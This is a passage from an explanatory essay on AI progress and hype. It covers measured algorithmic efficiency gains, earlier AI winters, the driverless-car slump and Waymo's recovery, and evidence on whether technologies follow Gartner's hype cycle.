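Some breakthroughs save far more compute than others, which a simple count doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much individual changes to language models contributed, using a unit called compute-equivalent gain. A new method has a gain of 10 if the old one needs ten times as much training compute to reach the same result.

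The researchers first ran ablation experiments, in which they removed or replaced one component at a time. They trained small transformers with different activation functions, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and ways of encoding word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed prediction error. Most changes saved less than half the compute, a gain of less than 2x. The gains also overlapped, so the changes achieved less together than their separate results predicted. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7x over the LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced, but the combined changes achieved only 7.9x.

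This was puzzling, because an earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes to see whether the gain depends on scale. Suppose that prediction error, above a minimum that no model can beat, falls as a × C^(−α) for the old method and as b × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute. The gain from switching is then

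(a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. If β is larger, the gain grows with the budget. For example, if α were a fifth smaller than β, a thousand times more compute would quadruple the gain.

The transformer had a larger scaling exponent than the LSTM. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high error level and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Removing a modern transformer's post-2017 improvements barely changed its exponent, so those improvements helped small laboratories about as much as large ones.

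One other change depended on scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had advised spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, in a study known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute that developers typically used for notable models in 2023:

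| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP of compute, the total gain falls to about 20-fold. The total was 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses that figure. In both versions, the changes that don't depend on scale contribute a factor of only about 2.6, or 9 percent a year.

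The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest models had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the budgets the conclusions concern. A small error in the exponents would greatly change the total, although the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. The experiments stop at methods from 2023 and exclude reasoning models and human feedback, so they can't be used to rank the whole list of breakthroughs since 2012.

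The findings still complicate both forecasts. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. As developers scale up mixture-of-experts transformers, their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A laboratory could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years without finding anything new, as long as its compute kept growing. If investors stopped paying for larger training runs, much of that progress would stop too. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise a breakthrough like the transformer, since it may look unimpressive in a small experiment.

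### Better data and small improvements

AI can also improve a lot between breakthroughs. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment on the years 2019 to 2025 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on the combinations of seven public recipes for building a language model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and seven public collections of text. All the recipes used transformers, so the period included no change as large as the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

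The 2025 model recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the 2019 recipe to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Training on the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12. Most of the improvement in the text came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. For instance, developers trained a program to predict which pages would make a model more capable. These improvements to the text would not appear on a list of breakthroughs, but they saved more compute than six years of changes to the models.

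The two kinds of improvement overlapped here too. Together they gave a 1.57-fold saving per year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold you would get by multiplying the two factors.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. The main benefit of many changes was that they kept large training runs from breaking down, which let developers use more compute. Efficiency measures don't capture that benefit. Careful filtering of training text probably helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Filtering also can't keep producing gains forever, because the stock of web pages is limited. If synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training, can't extend that stock, this source of progress will slow down even if the number of breakthroughs doesn't change.

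### Estimates of yearly progress

Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, combines all of these sources. Epoch AI collected estimates for pretraining and found central values from about threefold to twentyfold a year, with error margins from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over five years, twofold progress compounds to a factor of 32 and fiftyfold progress to more than 300 million, so a forecaster could justify almost any date for AGI by choosing a rate from that range.

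The estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress for long. Researchers often have to estimate a trend from a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year. More likely, one company had used its compute less efficiently than the other.

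Other data give steadier but still uncertain results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that, after adjusting for better hardware, the cost of reaching a given score on a science test with openly available models fell 3.2-fold a year. The 90 percent range is 1.5 to 6.75. For image recognition, the training compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months, with a 95 percent range of four to 25 months.

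Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics tests as conventional models with about ten times the training compute, although they cost much more to run. At threefold a year, that tenfold gain equals about two years of progress, and the transformer's factor of 352 equals more than five. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the gain from reasoning models equals only one year of progress.

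Epoch AI is uneasy about a rate as high as tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold gain, yet their designs aren't very different. Better data could explain the discrepancy, and so could methods that work best at large scale. For the most recent period, Epoch AI leans towards better data, because models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. That improvement is also evidence against the idea that progress would stop as soon as budgets stopped growing.

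### Sudden jumps in other technologies

People sometimes expect a breakthrough to appear as a sudden jump in performance. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts (2015, last updated in 2021) looked for such jumps in 38 measures of technological progress. They measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same point. Ten jumps were clearly larger than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight.

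Such events are probably rarer than that result suggests, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even so, neither of the two AI trends they studied had a jump of more than ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet didn't produce one in image recognition either, although that comparison uses only two years of earlier contest results. Nearly everyone calls AlexNet a breakthrough, so a smooth performance chart is poor evidence that no breakthrough took place.

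Some inventions mainly changed the speed of later progress. The highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers found a new family of materials in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The transformer's larger exponent had a similar effect, giving it a modest advantage at first that grew as laboratories spent more.

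Jumps can also come from gradual improvement. AI Impacts found that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was centuries ahead of the trend in crossing speeds set by ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the record until one could carry enough fuel to cross. Similarly, an AI system's error rate could fall steadily with little effect on a profession until employers no longer need to check its work. The system could then have a large effect within a year or two, without a breakthrough at that point.

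## Earlier slumps: the two AI winters and driverless cars

Funding for AI research fell sharply around 1990 and, by most accounts, in the 1970s too. Driverless cars went through a slump from about 2020, when companies that had promised a revolution within a few years began to close or sell their projects. In all three cases, people had promised results by specific dates and failed to deliver them on time. Researchers kept working through each slump, and funding eventually returned.

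### The first AI winter

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate about 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. The leader of the Georgetown team predicted practical translation within three to five years. In 1964, after spending roughly $20 million, the US government appointed seven scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review the results. They concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government then cut most of the funding.

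Neural networks fell out of favour next. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved limits on what the simplest networks can compute. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights can make it answer yes only when exactly one of two on-off inputs is on. When both inputs are off, the sum is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold can't be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so that either input alone produces a yes. But then the two weights added together also exceed the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

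An extra layer of units solves the problem, but few researchers at the time knew how to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that networks with more layers would be no more useful, and most American researchers abandoned the subject until the mid-1980s.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, to assess the whole field. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published in 1973, Lighthill claimed only to describe how AI looks to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He concluded that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised, and he put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10 billion after ten, so a method that solves a toy problem can fail completely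 on a realistic one. The British government ended its support for AI research at most universities. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, criticized Lighthill's scholarship in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointing out that Lighthill listed many authors but no specific papers.

The American cuts came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. According to Techopedia, a technology reference site, MIT received a $2.2 million grant in 1963, but support at that level ended by the mid-1970s. Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military purpose. In 1976 DARPA also declined to renew a five-year programme on speech recognition, even though Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system had reached the target of understanding about 1,000 words. Harpy worked only if speakers kept to a restricted grammar, and the programme had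 produced nothing the agency could use.

Techopedia dates the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980, while other accounts start it with the ALPAC report in 1966. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the historian Haigh (2023) rejects the idea that it happened. He reports that membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. That is growth of about 23 percent a year. On a podcast from the TWiT network, he described a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while conference attendance grew and AI research spread to more countries.

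Haigh's membership figures measure interest rather than funding, so they don't show that the cuts were mild. But if an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, the 1970s meet at most one of the two conditions.

The military also stayed interested in AI. In 1981 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s, according to War on the Rocks. By then companies had started buying a new kind of AI program, and within two years governments were spending heavily again.

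### The second AI winter

The new programs were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write down after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that each computer order included the right parts, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Hundreds of companies followed. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason, translate and hold conversations. DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing programme, which cost about $1 billion over a decade and included a vehicle that was supposed to drive itself. In his history of the period, McIntosh counts this strategic rivalry, along with hype, among the causes of the later disillusionment.

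Some researchers saw the slump coming. At the field's leading conference in 1984, Drew McDermott opened a session called "The Dark Ages of AI" with the worry that "perhaps expectations about AI are too high". As *A History of AI* recounts, he asked his audience to imagine that within five years the big strategic bets and the startups would fail, and that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders until serious research stopped. An essay in Technology's Stories suggests that such warnings had little effect because the field depended for its funding on promises, even though people in AI's early booms rarely kept them.

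Expert systems failed for technical reasons. They worked for narrow tasks with explicit rules, but they broke down in situations that nobody had written a rule for, and specialists often couldn't explain how they made their own decisions. The rules also needed constant revision. Digital's staff, for example, had to change XCON each time the company changed its products.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 for a different reason. These were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used, and manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 of them by 1988. AI programmers switched to ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun, which had become fast enough to run the same programs for much less money. The Lisp machine manufacturers failed, which ruined their investors, but research became less expensive.

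DARPA's support shrank too. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, regarded expert systems as clever programming with little scientific content and cut their funding. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 after spending more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the time. Its engineers had built working parallel computers, but not a machine that could hold a conversation.

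In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares this episode with the current enthusiasm for language models. He observes that commercial potential drives the booms, but the busts also affect research funding. Around 1990, for example, university researchers lost grants partly because companies had bought disappointing software.

Historians disagree even more about when this winter ended. Many say the mid-1990s, when statistical methods were producing useful speech recognition, while others describe a two-decade slump that lasted until neural networks succeeded at image recognition. Several changes helped end it. Computers became cheaper, the web supplied data, and researchers had methods that could use both.

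### Driverless cars

Predictions about driverless cars were unusually specific. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. General Motors planned a robotaxi service for 2019.

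Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, kept moving the date for self-driving cars. In December 2015 he expected full autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that "next year for sure" there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

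The early demonstrations were real, but even a flawless test drive of a thousand miles is almost no evidence of safety. Americans have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to claim with 95 percent confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Rare situations, such as an unusual roadworks layout or a person behaving unpredictably, kept causing trouble long after the cars could handle ordinary traffic.

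Uber handed its self-driving unit to another company in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

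Waymo, which Google started as an internal project in 2009, was growing quickly by then. Human Progress recorded that its paid rides doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a week between May and August 2024. Oh reported in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that they had reached 500,000 by March 2026. Rides had therefore increased tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months. General Motors gave up on Cruise during this growth, so whether the industry was in a slump or a boom depended on the company.

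*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports the latest figures from California's regulator. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, which was a record but only 8 percent above the April peak. It had stopped using freeways for more than two months. In the third quarter, its cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger. The service still needed remote staff, who helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. Waymo (2025) had expected to reach a million rides a week across all its cities by the end of 2026.

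The business also loses money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so the exact loss on robotaxis is unknown.

Waymo raised $16 billion in February, $13 billion of it from Alphabet according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026), and borrowed another $5 billion in October. It has 4,000 vehicles and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo had already announced in 2018 that it would take up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar for its driverless service.

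### Driving anywhere, and learning like a teenager

In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun argued that AI understands language far better than the real world. As evidence, he said that nobody has built a "level 5" self-driving car, whereas any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which draws on the Korea Herald. Level 5, the top of the standard scale for automated driving, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's cars, which are at level 4, need no driver but operate only in areas the company has already mapped, as Infobae's *Waymo cerró un préstamo de USD 5.000 millones* (2026) explains.

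However, people in 15 American cities can now pay for a ride in a driverless car. Waymo (2026) also claims that its cars had 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company calculated that figure itself, but serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so 127 million miles is enough to detect a large difference in their rate.

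This reply refutes the claim that driverless cars were only hype, but not LeCun's claim about driving anywhere and learning quickly, because Waymo's service doesn't demonstrate either ability.

LeCun's comparison with teenagers is somewhat unfair. By the age of 16, a person has spent years watching objects move and predicting what other people will do, and driving lessons add only the last part of what a driver needs to know. But LeCun thinks machines lack that general understanding, so anyone who raises this objection accepts much of his argument. He chairs AMI Labs, a company that develops world models (learned simulations of how an environment behaves), so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

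Slow learning mainly costs a robotaxi company money, because the company can collect millions of miles of data, map one city after another and put the same software in every car. AGI would have to learn driving and thousands of other skills without a separate programme like this for each one. Waymo's success is therefore better evidence that a disappointing technology can recover commercially than that AGI is close.

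### Research during the slumps

The slumps reduced research without stopping it. Several methods that became important later date from years when AI was out of fashion:

| Year | Work | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Paul Werbos describes how to train networks with several layers (backpropagation) | Training almost all neural networks |
| 1975–76 | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM apply statistical models to speech | The standard approach to speech recognition for three decades |
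| 1980 | Kunihiko Fukushima builds a layered network for recognising patterns | A forerunner of convolutional networks |
| 1989 | LeCun's group trains a convolutional network on handwritten digits | Image recognition after 2012 |
| 1989 | Christopher Watkins develops Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning | DeepMind's game-playing systems of the 2010s |
| 1990 | IBM researchers learn translation from pairs of translated sentences | Online translation until about 2016 |

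Werbos's method overcame the obstacle that had discouraged researchers after *Perceptrons*, although it became widely known only in 1986. IBM's work revived machine translation, which ALPAC had helped shut down. Haigh argues in *Between the Booms* that AI became more pluralistic in the second winter because people had lost faith in the dominant approaches, which made room for new ideas. Some funding also moved to statistical methods. In 1992 a DARPA grant helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collected the speech and text those methods needed.

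The table lists only successes, and nobody knows which ideas went undiscovered because a student chose another field. The table also doesn't show that more money would have produced the benefits sooner. LeCun's network, for example, still needed faster computers and more labelled photographs.

Research was also cheap then. LeCun's group trained its 1989 network in about three days on a single workstation, so a slump in AI investment could hardly have prevented the experiment. A university could still do work of that size today, but it couldn't train a frontier model. So a new slump might not reduce the supply of ideas much, but it might make it harder to recognise those that, like the transformer, show their full advantage only at large scale.

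### Who pays now

The present boom differs from the earlier ones most clearly in its customers:

| | 1970s | Around 1990 | Driverless cars from 2020 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Governments, especially defence agencies | Governments and corporate buyers | Carmakers, technology companies and outside investors | Large technology companies, outside investors and lenders |
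| Revenue | Almost none | Real, but from specialised products | Small, with heavy losses | Large and growing quickly |
| Breadth of use | Research laboratories | Large firms with trained staff | Some cities | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Dependence on a few funders | Very high | High | High | High |

In the 1970s a few officials could cause an AI winter because research funding was so concentrated. The federal government provided the vast majority of funding for computing research at American universities, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). The National Academies add that most federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. When one agency changed its priorities, the leading laboratories had no comparable source of funding.

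No official has that power today, and AI companies have income from ordinary customers, which Lighthill's contemporaries never had. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that Google's Gemini app alone has a billion users. If some companies cancel their AI projects, others will probably keep paying for programming tools and chatbots. This makes a collapse of the whole field less likely than in 1974, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for ever larger training runs.

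Those still depend on a handful of companies. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50 times what Strategic Computing cost in ten years, or nearly 20 times after adjusting for inflation. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash that quarter, and it raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds. IBTimes UK puts the company's cash and marketable securities at $265.1 billion, so it could keep spending at this rate for some time, but lenders and shareholders now have more influence over how long.

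Waymo and Cruise show how much can depend on a single parent company. Alphabet tolerated years of losses at Waymo and now has a growing service, while General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. A similar decision at one AI laboratory would matter far less if its rivals carried on, as Waymo did, than if investors came to doubt all of them at once.

### The odds of another slump

Three cases show that a boom in AI can end in a slump and that a slump can end too, but they are too few to show how likely the next slump is. With three slumps in three booms, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 80 percent chance that the present boom ends the same way. Counting only the two AI winters lowers the chance to 75 percent, or to 50 percent if Haigh is right that the 1970s don't count as a slump.

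The bigger problem is that these cases are a biased sample. People remember them because funding collapsed, so the list leaves out booms that slowed gradually to ordinary growth. It also tends to leave out technologies that never recovered, because few people compile their histories. Passenger airships, for example, had a boom but never recovered from the slump that began in 1937.

The lengths of the slumps vary just as widely. The driverless car slump lasted only a few years for the industry and hardly affected Waymo, while the second AI winter lasted between seven and twenty years, depending on the historian. To estimate how often high expectations lead to a slump, researchers need a large sample of technologies chosen before their outcomes were known.

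## Whether technologies follow Gartner's curve

Gartner's hype cycle charts are the closest thing to a sample of technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. The firm's analysts have been placing technologies on the curve since 1995, so people can check old charts against what happened next. The few who have done this found that most technologies don't follow the curve. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth go from excitement to disappointment to widespread adoption. Of those that reach the disappointment stage, about six in ten never recover.

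### The origin of the curve

Howard Fosdick, a computing consultant, published a similar idea in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992), three years before Gartner did. He drew two curves for a successful business technology, one for how useful it was to companies' computing departments and one for how much publicity it got. People could measure publicity by counting trade-press articles, conferences and advertisements. The publicity came first, as with IBM's DB2 database software, which got most of its attention between 1983 and 1985. DB2 became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990, by which time the trade press had moved on.

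Fosdick thought this happened because the people who promote new technology gain from excitement. Trade papers need headlines, and vendors need products that sound up to date. He was an industry analyst himself and admitted that there was good money in talks about trends and hardly any in talks about mature technology. He supported his curves with three examples but conceded that he couldn't verify them with numbers.

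Jackie Fenn drew Gartner's version soon after she joined the firm. It has one line instead of two, and John Bunyan's allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* inspired the names of its stages. Fosdick says Gartner adopted his concept, often without crediting him. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report for the firm's clients, Linden and Fenn (2003) credit "Howard Fosdick and others" only with observing that hype comes before maturity.

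According to Fosdick, people stop talking about a technology because it works and no longer seems new, whereas Fenn says they stop because it has disappointed them. Expert systems could illustrate either explanation. In 1992, during the second AI winter, Fosdick described them as a useful niche technology that companies had adopted on a large scale once the programs ran on ordinary business computers. A drop in publicity is therefore weak evidence that a technology has failed.

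### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner's analysts place a technology on the curve by reaching a consensus on how much hype surrounds it and how mature it is, according to Linden and Fenn. In the early phases, when nobody knows much about how well it works, they rely mostly on the amount of hype. Later they give more weight to performance and adoption. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* lists stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries among the evidence they use. Neither account includes a formula for turning the evidence into a position.

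Hype therefore produces the curve's first rise, while better products and growing adoption produce the second. Suppose excitement about a new product fades after three years. If the product starts selling widely in its second year, there is no trough. If it starts in the sixth year, the trough lasts about three years, and if it starts in the twentieth, about 17. If the product never works well enough, there is no recovery. Nobody can tell from the shape of the curve which of these to expect, because that depends on how long engineers need to fix the product's faults. Hassabis and his critics disagree about how long that will take for AI.

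Gartner's own figures for the length of the cycle vary just as much. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. Mark Raskino, another Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that cycles can last from 10 to 30 years. By 2025 the firm wrote that an innovation often takes three to five years to go through the cycle.

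Linden and Fenn also described several exceptions to the standard path:

| Path | What happens | Their example in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Companies adopt the technology with little fanfare, and it skips the peak and the trough | Text messaging |
| Phoenix | Enthusiasm and disillusionment keep returning | Artificial intelligence |
| Ghost | The technology works, but too few people want it | Video on demand |
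| Embedded | It disappears into other products | Push technology, which sends users updates they haven't asked for individually |
| Extinct | A competitor replaces it before it becomes mainstream | Analog high-definition television |
| Niche | It succeeds only in narrow applications | Expert systems |

Together with the standard path, these exceptions cover almost anything that could happen to a technology. Gartner could explain a quick success, a permanent failure or a third AI winter equally well after it happened. The classification also isn't final, since video on demand later became an ordinary way to watch television. To test whether the curve is useful for forecasting, researchers have to count how many technologies take the standard path.

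### Tests of the curve

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Steinert and Leifer compared some of Gartner's placements with outside data. From the 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009, they tested three: tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it. For each one, they counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure users' interest. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base its placements on a mathematical model.

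Three energy technologies are too few to show how often the curve holds. The study also has a more basic problem, because nobody can check a position on a chart without knowing what the vertical axis measures. Linden and Fenn labelled it "visibility" in 2003, while Gartner now says it measures expectations. The two can move in opposite directions. Cruise became much more visible after its accident in San Francisco, but hardly anyone expected more of the company. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) also criticize the model for mixing expectation and visibility unclearly, and add that a measure suited to one group of people may not suit another.

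Academic studies have found the pattern in some industries. Shi and Herniman describe research by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand stated expectations about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. All three of the fuel technologies they studied showed signs of a hype cycle. However, researchers usually pick technologies that have already attracted attention, so such studies can't show how common the pattern is.

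Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched the literature for evidence supporting the model. According to Shi and Herniman, Dedehayir and Steinert suggested that a technology may have several hypes because different groups follow different media. Early adopters, for instance, read technical publications, and later ones follow the mainstream press. Shi and Herniman themselves complain that the literature mostly confirms that hype exists, by counting patents, news stories or searches, without explaining why it rises and falls.

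Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, could find no retrospective of Gartner's charts of emerging technologies, so he wrote one, as he recounts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Gartner's predictions held up "not that well", according to Icon Ventures. Few technologies had gone through an identifiable cycle. Many others died, and some "make progress when nobody is looking", in the words of *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post that summarises his findings. Gartner also failed to spot most of the important technologies of the period early on. Speech recognition, a branch of AI, looked nearly finished on the first chart in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

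*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024) extended Mullany's review and estimated that a fifth of technologies complete Gartner's sequence and that six in ten of those that enter the trough fail to leave it. If both estimates cover the same technologies, and recovering means reaching widespread adoption, then the fifth that recover are four in ten of those that enter the trough. Half of all technologies must therefore enter it (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). About 30 percent enter it and stay there, and about 50 percent never enter it.

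If these figures are right, someone who knows only that a technology is in the trough should give it a 40 percent chance of recovery. Gartner's curve shows every technology recovering from a trough, so it overstates that chance, and it leaves out the many technologies that succeed without a slump. A forecaster who starts from the average technology therefore shouldn't assume that AI must go through a slump before it succeeds, or that a slump means it will later succeed.

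### Problems with using Gartner's charts as data

The reviews by Mullany and The Economist have a larger sample than the academic tests, but Gartner chose which technologies to include. Its early charts may have left out many that succeeded quietly, so the true share that skips the trough could be even higher.

Name changes also make technologies hard to track across the charts. Linden and Fenn give the example of machine learning and statistical regression, which merged to become data mining in the 1990s. If a label disappears from the charts, the technology may have failed, merged with another one or become part of something everyone uses. Anyone who counts every missing label as a failure will underestimate how many technologies recover.

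Gartner's analysts also help judge whether their own predictions came true. An analyst who believes in the curve and placed a technology at the peak two years ago has a reason to put it in the trough now. A fair test needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the analyst's judgment, such as sales or the number of users.

The main results of these tests do not include an estimate of how long a trough lasts. Researchers could count the years a technology spends in the trough on successive charts, but averaging only the technologies that recovered would understate the time. Suppose four of ten technologies recover after three years and the other six are still in the trough after ten. The average would be three years, even though most of the group has already spent ten years there. Some of the six might also recover later, so counting them all as failures now could overstate how many fail. The tests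 therefore provide no basis for saying that an AI slump would last two years rather than twenty.

The 40 percent figure is also a poor fit for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Linden and Fenn wrote that when a technology's recovery begins, often much less than 5 percent of its potential market has adopted it. Generative AI already has hundreds of millions of users. That makes it much less likely to disappear than a technology that few people outside a pilot project have tried, although investors could lose money even if users stay.

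### AI on Gartner's charts

In 2023 Gartner put generative AI at the top of the peak on its chart for artificial intelligence. A year later it had passed the peak and was close to the trough, as THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported. Gartner placed it in the trough in 2025 and 2026. These positions match the first part of the curve well.

But investment hasn't followed the same path. In its June 2024 report, Gartner wrote that most generative AI had yet to deliver the business value people expected, a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. The same sentence said that AI investment was at a record level. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* described investment as continuing steadily, and Gartner then forecast a large increase for 2026:

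| Year | Position of generative AI | Gartner on AI investment or spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Past the peak | "has reached a new high" |
| 2025 | In the trough | "continued, steady investment" |
| 2026 | In the trough | Spending forecast to rise 49.5 percent, to $2.7 trillion |

The forecast for 2026 implies that spending in 2025 was about $1.8 trillion (2.7 / 1.495). Gartner therefore expects spending to rise by roughly $900 billion in 2026, while generative AI is in the trough.

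This is quite different from the trough that Linden and Fenn described in 2003, in which suppliers failed or merged, media interest faded, and investors could buy shares cheaply because a small bubble had burst. Someone who expects a slump could reply that such a trough is still to come, since customers often become disappointed before investors do. That may be right, but Gartner has now put generative AI in the trough for two years in a row while spending kept rising, so the argument depends on the financial figures.

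The placement doesn't imply that AI has stopped improving either. Linden and Fenn wrote that suppliers keep improving their products during the trough, using what they learned from early customers. Gartner (2026) says in its summary of this year's AI chart that businesses' concerns about generative AI have moved from what models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay off financially. A company can have these problems even while models keep improving.

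Gartner's 2025 chart put AGI more than ten years from the plateau, the point at which a technology reaches mainstream adoption. That estimate is compatible with Hassabis's forecast of two or three years, which is about when AGI will be built. If a laboratory builds AGI in 2029 and most companies take until 2037 to adopt it, both forecasts will be right. Gartner's public summary of the 2026 chart doesn't give a position for AGI, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra has changed the firm's estimate.

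### New names for similar technology

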